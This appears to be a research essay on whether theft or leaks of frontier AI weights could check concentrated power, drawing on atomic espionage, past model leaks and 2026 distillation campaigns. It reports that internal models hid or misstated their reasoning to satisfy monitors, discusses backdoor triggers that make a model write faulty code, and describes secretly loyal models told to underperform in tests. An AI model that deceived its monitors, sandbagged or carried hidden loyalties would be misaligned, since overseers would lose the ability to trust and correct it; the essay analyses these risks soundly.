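A thief who wants to stop depending on further thefts has to build the next model. Stolen weights are of limited help with that because they come without the training data, the code, the records of failed experiments or the people who learned from them. The research behind a model can cost far more than the final training runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, and most of its lessons remain with the developer's staff.

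The model itself might contain some of this knowledge. Banerjee suggests that if a developer trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could ask the model about the developer's methods. One reader of Banerjee's post replied that today's models cannot explain how their developers trained them, and that this information is probably not in their training data. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets. This second possibility seems to weaken the limit more, since code and ideas are harder to protect than weights.

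A thief can also use the copy to train another model. A company that distils a rival's model without having the weights must avoid account bans and pay for each answer, while a thief can generate as many answers as its chips allow. Training on these answers alone would produce a model about as good as the copy. Ord describes a way to produce a better one, which DeepMind used for its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

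1. A network looked at a position and suggested promising moves.
2. A search program used the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue. The combination played better than the network alone, but much more slowly.
3. The combination played 25,000 games against itself.
4. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the slower combination chose. It then started again with the improved network.

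Language models might improve in the same way. A developer would let a model reason for a long time, keep the best answers and train a new model to produce them quickly. This works most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, though Ord thinks it may be possible elsewhere. A thief with the weights could try this too, but would need a lot of compute and engineers who can run large training jobs.

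The lack of know-how therefore matters much more to some thieves than to others. A criminal group could use a stolen model but would have little hope of improving on it. Some Chinese companies already train models less than a year behind the best, and they could learn from a stolen model without reconstructing everything the developer knew.

### Whether the thief can trust it

A developer that expects theft can prepare the model for it, but the secret phrase Banerjee describes would expose a stolen copy only if the developer could send the phrase to it. A state that runs the model on a closed network therefore has little to fear. A state that wants millions of its citizens and businesses to use the model would find it much harder to keep foreigners from testing it. The need for secrecy may therefore keep a thief from using all its chips.

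The same technique could in principle plant something more harmful. A model might work normally until it encountered a certain phrase or situation, then write faulty code or give bad advice. A thief could test the copy extensively but would not know what to look for. Further training might remove the hidden behaviour, but the thief could not be sure it had. That doubt would matter far more to a general deciding whether to connect the model to weapons than to someone using it to write fraudulent emails.

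A stolen model may also misbehave in ways nobody intended. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the strongest internal models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some hid their reasoning, or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A thief would face the same problem without the developer's monitoring systems or the researchers who know the model best.

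A stolen copy would still be useful despite all this. But a careful thief would probably use it first for work that people can check, and the most powerful uses would probably take the longest to become safe enough to try.

### A model that speeds up research

A model that speeds up AI research is the main exception, because it can leave the thief better off even after the copy is out of date. Banerjee supposes that the leader has an unreleased model that makes its research five times as fast. If a rival normally trails by six months, then over the next six months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. The rival, still working at the old pace, only reaches the point where the leader began. The gap grows from six months to thirty.

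Suppose the rival steals the model on the first day. If its research also became five times as fast, it would make thirty months of progress and remain six months behind. But the gain in speed comes from running many AI researchers and experiments at once, and a rival with fewer chips can run fewer of them. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. If the same ratio applies here, the rival's research becomes about 2.6 times as fast as it was before the theft. The rival then makes about sixteen months of progress and finishes about twenty months behind.

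| Case | Rival's research speed | Gap after six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 30 months |
| Theft, but fewer chips than the leader | 2.6 | 20 months |
| Theft, with the full benefit of the model | 5 | 6 months |

An ordinary copy would be worthless after those six months, because the rival's own models would have caught up with it. In this case, the theft has saved the rival ten months of progress even on the less favourable assumption, and the rival keeps what it has learned. It might save up to six months more if it could build directly on the stolen model instead of its own weaker ones.

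The rival does not overtake the leader in any of these cases. It would need more compute or better ideas to do so, or the leader would have to slow down. The leader might also use its faster research to build a model that speeds up research still more, and the rival would then have to steal again. The multiplier of five and the steady pace over six months are both assumptions. The example shows only that the value of the theft depends heavily on how many chips the rival has, even when the stolen model improves research.

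Some evidence suggests that models worth stealing for this purpose already exist. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model it called a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Anthropic used the model heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks, and had no plans to release it. The company said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, two of its earlier models.

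By November the difference seems to have grown. Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models were advancing rapidly in AI research, mathematics, science and hacking. Mills relies mainly on unnamed sources, but some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. However, neither a proof nor insiders' descriptions measure the research multiplier, and a model that can prove famous theorems may speed up a whole company's work by much less than five times.

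People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Mills. Keeping them internal would make each model more valuable to steal. It would also make ordinary estimates of the lead misleading, since they mostly compare released models. If an internal model is three months ahead of the best public model, a rival six months behind the public model is nine months behind the internal one.

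### What a public leak would add

A public leak adds only the difference in capability between the leaked model and the best open-weight one. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a difference in score about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate on the same index was three months.

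Other methods give different estimates. Using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the gap was 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from nearly ten at the end of 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, still cites an older estimate of six months to a year.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public sets and eight to ten months behind on the eight private sets. The private sets are probably the better guide to how a model will do on new problems, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that are already public.

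The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, a reader worked out that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, was five months behind one group of closed models that it matched and eight or nine months behind another. An estimate of four months is therefore probably too low for many practical uses, and ten months looks like a reasonable upper limit for models that companies have released.

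If a released frontier model leaked, the public would get open weights of that quality four to ten months early. The advantage would shrink to nothing over the same period as new open models came out. Few individuals own the chips to run such a model, so at first the main beneficiaries would be companies, universities and governments that do. The public would gain more from a leak of an unreleased model. If the best open model were four months behind the best released model, and the leaked model were three months ahead of the best released model, the public would gain seven months.

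## What earlier thefts and leaks did

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, so evidence about how theft affects power has to come from other cases. Soviet spies took the design of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and one of them defended this as a check on an American monopoly. Between 2022 and 2024, the weights of three AI models leaked. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese firms of distilling American models on a huge scale. These cases can show who benefited from the copying, how much time they saved, and whether the leader lost anything.

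### What the atomic spies passed on

Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1944, while on holiday in New York, he went to the American Communist Party's office to look for a Soviet contact. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall*, his first report covered the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory and the basic science of the implosion bomb. He later passed on details of that bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium.

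Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis to England, also spied at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets how implosion worked and sent them data on separating uranium and some early work on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

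The implosion design that spies gave the Soviets helped them work around a shortage of good uranium ore. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's good ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from poor ore was slow and expensive. The Soviets could use the poor ore to make plutonium instead, but a plutonium bomb needs the harder implosion design, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the West's failure to protect its designs undermined its control of uranium. Stolen weights could undermine export controls on chips in much the same way, because the thief avoids the enormous amount of computing that training requires.

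Moscow received the design of the American atomic bomb from two separate spies, which made it more believable. A single set of plans might have been an FBI trap, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. A state that stole an AI model could not easily check it this way, because a second copy of the same weights would contain the same hidden flaws.

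### Why Hall did it

According to KGB files copied by Alexander Vassiliev, a former officer of the agency, Hall said in 1944 that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible weapon. Since nobody could take it away from the other countries, he said, the Soviets should follow the work closely so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference. Half a century later, after the US government published the decoded cables that exposed him, Hall defended his spying by suggesting that without it the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He also said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous.

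The historian Alex Wellerstein distrusts Hall's later account. In *Why spy?* (2015), he points out that the balance of power was easier to invoke in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that ego had a lot to do with the 19-year-old's decision to spy. Hall was already talking about blackmail in 1944, according to the KGB notes, which is partial evidence against Wellerstein's doubt. But the notes also weaken Hall's defence, because he thought that only the Soviet Union deserved the bomb. He wanted his preferred side to have it and accepted that the other side would too, which is different from trying to create an even balance between two powers he distrusted equally.

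An AI researcher who stole weights to prevent a monopoly could have the same mixed motives. Hall also gave his material to a government rather than to the public, although he said he acted for the good of the world.

### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, spying cut the American monopoly from six or seven years to four.

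Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved much time, though he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty. Soviet scientists checked and adapted everything the spies sent, and he thinks the checking may have taken as long as the original work would have. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to measure, because the Soviets repeated the work independently. Most of the labour of building a bomb went into producing the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), and the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves.

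*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right. It also concedes that Holloway's figure looks like an expert's guess rather than a calculation. Two or three years is plausible, but nobody can rule out one year.

Some of the help came from the Americans. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. Five days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, partly because it expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. The report left out many technical details, but it gave Soviet engineers a checklist of problems to solve and a general guide to separating uranium. The spies then supplied some of the missing details. An AI company that releases a model and publishes a description of it gives its rivals similar help by showing them what is possible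 and roughly how to do it.

Holloway adds that the Soviets could use the intelligence so well because their own physicists were so advanced. This weakens the argument that theft prevents entrenchment. The country that gained most from the theft would have ended the American monopoly by about 1952 whatever Hall did, and a weaker country that could never have built a bomb on its own would have got much less out of the same 10,000 pages.

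### Whether an earlier balance was safer

Hall's defence is that two nuclear powers deterred each other, whereas a single one might have used its weapons freely. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but for the first four of those years only the United States had them. Something other than Soviet weapons must have restrained it, at least until 1949.

So Hall's claim can apply only to the two or three years that the spying may have saved the Soviets, from 1949 to 1951 or 1952. Those years include the first part of the Korean War, when the United States was fighting China and had the strongest reason to consider nuclear weapons. If the Soviet bomb deterred the United States from using them then, that would support Hall's claim.

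But the Soviet bomb may also have helped to start the Korean War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, in part because he believed his new weapons would deter the Americans. If the Soviets had not yet tested a bomb, he might have refused again, and the war might have started later or not at all. The essay argues that this holds even if Gordin is right that the spying saved no time, because without it Stalin's scientists would have been less certain of success.

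Stalin had other reasons to change his mind. The Communists had won the civil war in China, and the United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea. He was also wrong that the bomb would deter the Americans, who intervened anyway. It is therefore uncertain how much the Soviet bomb contributed to the war, and equally uncertain whether it restrained the Americans during it. But the war did happen, while Hall's defence assumes that without the Soviet bomb the war would still have broken out and the United States would have used nuclear weapons in it.

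The spying also did political damage. After the war, governments discussed placing nuclear weapons under international control. The discovery in 1946 that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviets may have made an agreement less likely. The plan might well have failed anyway, since the United States and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to distrust each other. Still, the case suggests that a theft can hurt negotiations once the victim discovers it, even if the stolen information saves the thief no time.

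The atomic case gives limited support to the argument that theft protects against concentrated power. The theft of atomic secrets weakened the United States and strengthened the Soviet Union, which went on to restrain it for decades. But most of that restraint would have come anyway a few years later, and in the meantime the theft may have made war more likely.

### The secret that Groves kept

The Manhattan Project was famous for its secrecy, yet according to Wellerstein its security force did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Its officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but catching Soviet agents was not the most urgent of their jobs.

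General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried a great deal that Congress would learn how much he was spending and cut off the money, or would subject the project's leaders to damaging investigations after the war. The security system was therefore meant to keep American politicians and the public from learning that the project existed, and to stop the scientists from seeing the whole of it, and it did both. Groves later told Congress that the system had mainly been there to prevent leaks and careless talk, not to find disloyal employees. Catching spies was also harder because responsibility for it was split between the FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other.

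The result was close to the worst possible for anyone worried about concentrated power. Secrecy let a small group of officials escape oversight by their own legislature, but it didn't stop the foreign government that most wanted the design from getting it twice. A government that kept an AI project secret might repeat this, because hiding a project's existence from elected politicians doesn't ensure that the weights are safe from a determined state.

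### Where the comparison with weights fails

The spies gave the Soviet Union instructions for making an atomic bomb, but it still had to build reactors, separate materials and assemble the bomb. Weights are a finished product, so at first they are more useful than a stolen bomb design if the thief has the chips to run them. Chips play a role similar to uranium's in the 1940s, except that a model needs more computing for each additional task, while a bomb needs its fissile material only once.

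The designs also kept their value for longer. A 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1955, and a country with a handful of them could threaten a rival that had hundreds. The Soviet Union could therefore restrain the United States while far behind it. A year-old AI model may be of little use against a newer one, so a thief may have to keep up with the leader to restrain it at all. If AI turns out to provide a few capabilities that deter a leader no matter how far behind their holder is, such as reliable attacks on power grids, the atomic case will be a better guide than it is now.

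Stolen weights are less useful than stolen bomb plans in one way, because they give the thief a model but teach it little about how to build the next one. A country that copies a bomb from plans also learns how to make bombs. The Soviets came out of their theft with reactors, trained engineers and a working industry.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

The three AI leaks are closer in form to the theft of frontier weights, because they involved actual model weights. In October 2022, intruders took NovelAI's image models and source code. NovelAI had built the models by taking Stable Diffusion, an open model published that August, and training it further on a large collection of anime-style drawings. Hobbyists ran the stolen models on home computers and blended them with other versions of Stable Diffusion, and many later anime models descend from those mixtures.

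The leak probably saved the hobbyists months at most, because another group was already training Stable Diffusion on similar drawings and giving away the results as Waifu Diffusion. NovelAI kept its paying customers and released better models. NovelAI wasn't the leader in image generation, so the leader lost nothing, and the most valuable part of what NovelAI lost had come from an open release.

Meta's LLaMA was much more capable for its time. In February 2023 Meta announced four versions, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread too widely for that to work.

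Developers built on LLaMA quickly. Within days, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. A team at Stanford trained the same version to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The Stanford team had Meta's permission to use the weights, so it did not need the leak. But the leak let thousands of people without permission use the same method, and many did.

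In May 2023 a memo leaked as well, in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over this crowd of volunteers, and that the clear winner was Meta, which was getting their improvements for free. Later evidence has weakened the first claim. OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, and no descendant of LLaMA's first version came close to it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models like Stanford's that year and found that they had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge or reasoning. Raters who saw only a few answers could easily miss the difference.

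The memo's remark about Meta has proved more accurate. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 openly, allowed most companies to use it commercially, and went on to build a strategy around open models. The leak may have encouraged this, though Meta had published research models before. The leak seems to have given the public access to models of this kind somewhere between two and five months earlier. The start-up MosaicML published an open model about as good as the smallest LLaMA in May, two months after the leak, and Llama 2 came out four and a half months after the leak.

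A model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face in late January 2024. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold only through its own service, and it scored not far below GPT-4 on some of their tests. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked an old model in compressed form. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2. Mensch took the leak lightly, and Mistral announced a stronger model the following month. By April both Mistral and Meta had openly released models at least as good, so the leak gave the public a model of this quality less than three months early.

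| Leak | Who gained | Time gained | Did the leader lose ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Hobbyists | A few months at most | No; NovelAI was not the leader |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Hobbyists, academics, start-ups | Two to five months | No visible loss; Meta may have gained |
| Miqu, 2024 | Hobbyists | Under three months | No; Mistral was a challenger |

The time gained in each case is an estimate based on when comparable models became free to download. All three leaks fit the view that a public leak gives outsiders a short head start on what they would soon have had anyway. None of them tested whether a leak can break a monopoly, because none involved the best model in the world. The leaked models came from a small company, a challenger, and a large company that was behind OpenAI and soon decided to give its models away. These cases therefore don't show that a leak of the leader's best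 model would be equally harmless to the leader.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is the closest current case to theft from the leading developers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, using almost 25,000 accounts, in a letter to two US senators described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the number of accounts it attributed to Alibaba had risen more than fivefold.

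| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures should not be added. According to Anthropic, each request in the larger campaign included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and Alibaba then turned the transcripts into training data for three versions of its Qwen model. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

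The Chinese side rejects the charges. Alibaba had not responded to June requests for comment from Reuters and the state-owned *Global Times*. A former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". China's Commerce Ministry answered in July, after American officials made similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. It said there was no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry repeated that the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

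That month the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory on the Chinese campaigns. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and say it greatly shortened their timelines and cut their costs.

### How much of the firms' progress it explains

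The agencies' claim goes further than their evidence. They list the American models that each firm used and the skills it wanted to copy, but they don't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and those two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 could not have contributed to the original R1, whose release shook the stock market.

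DeepSeek is the hardest case for the agencies' view because it made the most famous advance but ran the smallest recorded campaign against Claude. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on the company's next major model and were probably the work of a small team. It considers Moonshot's and MiniMax's use much broader. However, according to the advisory, DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

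According to the advisory, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later, when the US government restricted it. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days to collect answers and train on them, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. A developer could use such data to refine a nearly finished model, but could hardly build one with 2.8 trillion parameters from it. The Commerce Ministry similarly cites the very short intervals between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the charges. But the last stage of training can improve coding and reasoning a great deal, and Moonshot had been distilling older models since mid-2025.

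If each of the 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the total would be some 300 billion tokens. That is under 1% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba said it had trained Qwen 3. If the exchanges were ten times as long, as programming sessions can be, the share would be about 8%. Either way, most of a model's knowledge must come from other data. But a strong model's step-by-step reasoning is far more useful for training than the average web page, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

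Chinese researchers have found signs of distillation in Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which got the models to ignore what they had been taught about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation but don't prove it, because a model can also pick them up from the large amount of text on the web written by American chatbots.

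*Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* offers a more modest explanation, that independent companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of good training data, which the technology giants have. The accusations against Alibaba, one of those giants, weaken the claim about the giants but not the one about the independent companies, and the emphasis on data seems right. Distillation gives a company that already has chips, engineers and a large trained model a cheap supply of expert examples. It probably explains a good part of how quickly the Chinese firms caught up in programming and multi-step tasks, but much less of their ability to train frontier-scale models at all.

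The most convincing test would be to stop the distillation and see whether the firms fall behind, but so far nobody has managed to stop it for long enough to find out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

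### Whether the leaders lost ground

The German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks within weeks of Fable's launch, partly because of distillation.

The commercial damage is harder to find. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, expected investors to worry mainly that Anthropic could not defend its profits from cheap imitators. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook thought the copying might even advertise the original, since American businesses did not yet trust Chinese models. Ritter also called Anthropic's revenue growth "incredible", though he questioned how long the company could sustain it. Osmonbekov wrote in June that a listing later in the year could value the company at $1 trillion.

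This resembles what happened after the LLaMA leak. Copying narrowed the gap in ability, but the leading companies kept growing because customers also pay for reliability, computing capacity and the next model. A rival with the actual weights would have a better product than one that had only distilled the model, but would face the same problem selling it.

Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, its most restricted models, which the general public could not use. Distillation, the kind of copying that has done most to narrow the gap so far, would not work against a company that keeps its best model to itself. A rival would have to steal the weights or build its own model.

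## Which monopolies theft can check

A stolen copy checks concentrated power only if it reaches someone who can use it against whoever holds that power. The copy must reach competing sellers if a company dominates its market; citizens, courts and legislatures if the power belongs to a domestic faction; and other governments if a state threatens to dominate the world.

### A company over its market

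A theft barely affects a company's market power if the thief keeps the model private. Customers can't buy access to a model that an intelligence service keeps on a closed network, so the developer faces no new competition. Banerjee thinks a state could not profit from selling access to a stolen model unless the developer had never released it and it offered the best performance for its price. But selling access would reveal the theft, and the developer could respond by releasing the model.

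A public leak does more, since it lets others offer the leaked model without paying to develop it. According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly because a developer spends enormous sums before its first sale and very little on each additional customer. After a leak, anyone with enough chips could sell access to the model for little more than the cost of running it. A government or hospital that depended on the model could also keep using it if the developer raised prices or threatened to withdraw it, so the developer would find it harder to dictate terms or resist regulation.

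The law might not prevent this. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright largely does not cover weights, which courts could regard as purely functional. They write that no developer had tried to enforce its terms of use by seeking damages or a court order, though some accounts had been suspended. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes contracts as the last real line of defence, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, which someone who downloads a leaked file has not done. Trade secret law has a similar gap, since courts have consistently held, according to the consultancy Ocean Tomo, that a secret loses its protection for good once it enters the public domain, however it got there. Whoever broke into the developer's computers would still have committed a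 crime, but the developer might have little claim against people who later download the file.

Unsettled law can still deter large companies. A cloud provider that openly sold a stolen American model would risk being sued, losing its business with the developer and prompting a new statute against such sales. Hobbyists have less to lose, as the LLaMA leak showed, but they can't serve a frontier model to millions of people. Most of the firms that could are big cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models or have invested in companies that do. A host in a country that ignored the developer's claims might take the risk if it had enough chips.

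The leader's next release further limits the effect of a leak, since a leaked model loses most of its commercial value within months. A company would lose its market only after repeated leaks. Regular leaks might even reduce competition in the long run, because a company that depends on selling access to its models would struggle to raise money for the next one, while Google or Meta could fund training from advertising.

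### Why the case for openness is not a case for theft

Some of the best-known warnings about AI monopolies come from supporters of open release. The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 argue that competition from open weights keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They warn that if the most advanced AI exists only in a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure and a few providers control a critical technology. They also say that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

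The signatories thus count a breach among the dangers of closed models, and do not suggest that it would reduce the concentration they complain about. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique, but call unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern that deserves targeted legal and commercial measures. This is not surprising, since some signatories, such as Google and OpenAI, own models worth stealing. Axios reports that both companies signed after first abstaining. Other signatories, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, profit from those models.

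Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had linked theft to concentrated power more directly in a July 2024 blog post. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that models small enough to fit on a thumb drive are fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from being able to make theft harder. He concluded that if models were closed, a few big companies and hostile states would probably have the leading ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. The post, which Fortune (2025) quotes, also said that open-source AI would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

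Zuckerberg sees theft as part of the problem, because it gives the best models to a few well-equipped states in addition to the few companies that already have them, and leaves everyone else without access. His remedy is to publish the weights. If foreign spies will get them anyway, publication gives away little that was really secret and lets everyone else have them too.

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely theft is. Someone who agrees that companies guard their models badly could just as well conclude that companies should guard them better. If the companies succeeded, publishing the weights would give hostile states something they could not have stolen.

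Open release also has practical advantages over a leak. The developer can test the model first, withhold it if it seems too dangerous, and attach a licence that lets businesses use it. A leaked model has no such licence, and the legal doubts about using it would keep away many of the companies best able to compete with the leader.

But open release depends on the developer's willingness to publish, and Meta's has varied. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model, as Fortune recounts. In August 2026 he wrote that Meta would "resume" releasing open models. Meta then published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and announced plans to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026).

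Zuckerberg made that promise in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that proposes basing AI safety on a balance of power. On this view, he writes, the most dangerous scenario would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him about open-source AI, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

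Supporters of openness have least to offer in Zuckerberg's worst case, because the developer has already decided not to publish the model. Theft or leakage could still give others access to it.

### A faction over its own people

Forethought's report explains how a model that only a few people can use might lead to a coup. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

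1. The number of frontier projects shrinks. Costs rise, the first project to automate its own research pulls far ahead, or a government merges the projects to improve security.
2. The remaining projects withhold their strongest capabilities from the public because they are dangerous.
3. Inside a project, access narrows to a few people. Many employees lose it for security reasons, and AI replaces the researchers who used to need it, but a chief executive or head of state can demand unrestricted use.
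4. These few use the models to win elections, to hack the army's automated weapons, or to design and build weapons of their own without human workers who might raise the alarm.

A small group might not need a large force to take over a country. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Forethought argues that a small group would still find a takeover hard if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could keep it in check. This seems to support theft as a check, since a copy outside the project ends the group's exclusive access.

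But much depends on who has the copy. Forethought wants to share dangerous capabilities with groups including auditors, government safety institutes and legislators, who can inspect a project, cut its budget or take its leaders to court. A foreign intelligence service has no such authority. It might warn the country's politicians of a plot, but they would have good reason to distrust a warning from a hostile state. It might also say nothing and bargain with the new rulers, because it works for its own government, which may welcome turmoil in a rival country.

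A foreign theft could even help the plotters. Forethought expects leaders to demand exclusive access on security grounds, and discovering a spy would strengthen their case.

The report describes two other routes to a coup, in which AI systems in the army and civil service obey one person, either openly or secretly. A copy held abroad does not change whom those systems obey. A foreign intelligence service could search the stolen weights for a hidden loyalty, but Forethought recommends that auditors looking for one also get the training data and ideally the code. A service that found one might prefer to exploit it instead of exposing it.

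A copy held by the country's own government would be a better check on a company's executives, but it could shift the danger to government officials. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

A public leak would help citizens more than a private theft would. They would learn how capable the model was, which plotters have strong reason to hide. Forethought warns that a small group could order a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests. Opposition parties and newspapers could get legal and strategic advice from the same model as the people in power. Engineers could use it to find and fix security flaws before the plotters exploited them.

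Zuckerberg argues in his essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. This assumes that the courts still work and the government obeys them. A leak some time before a coup might help judges and legislators resist it, but after the coup, better legal arguments would achieve little.

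Citizens with the same weights as their government would also have far less power. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg relies on this difference to argue that wide access need not help criminals, because defenders such as the police and the army will have more compute and so get much more intelligence from the same models. If the government is the threat, that advantage works against its citizens. Forethought also warns that danger remains when many people have a model but only a few have the inference compute to get the best results from it.

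Most citizens would have to rent computing power in a data centre to run a leaked frontier model, and a government that had seized power could order every data centre in the country to refuse them. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more people can run AI. This would help foreign governments and exiles, but not people whose internet access the new rulers control.

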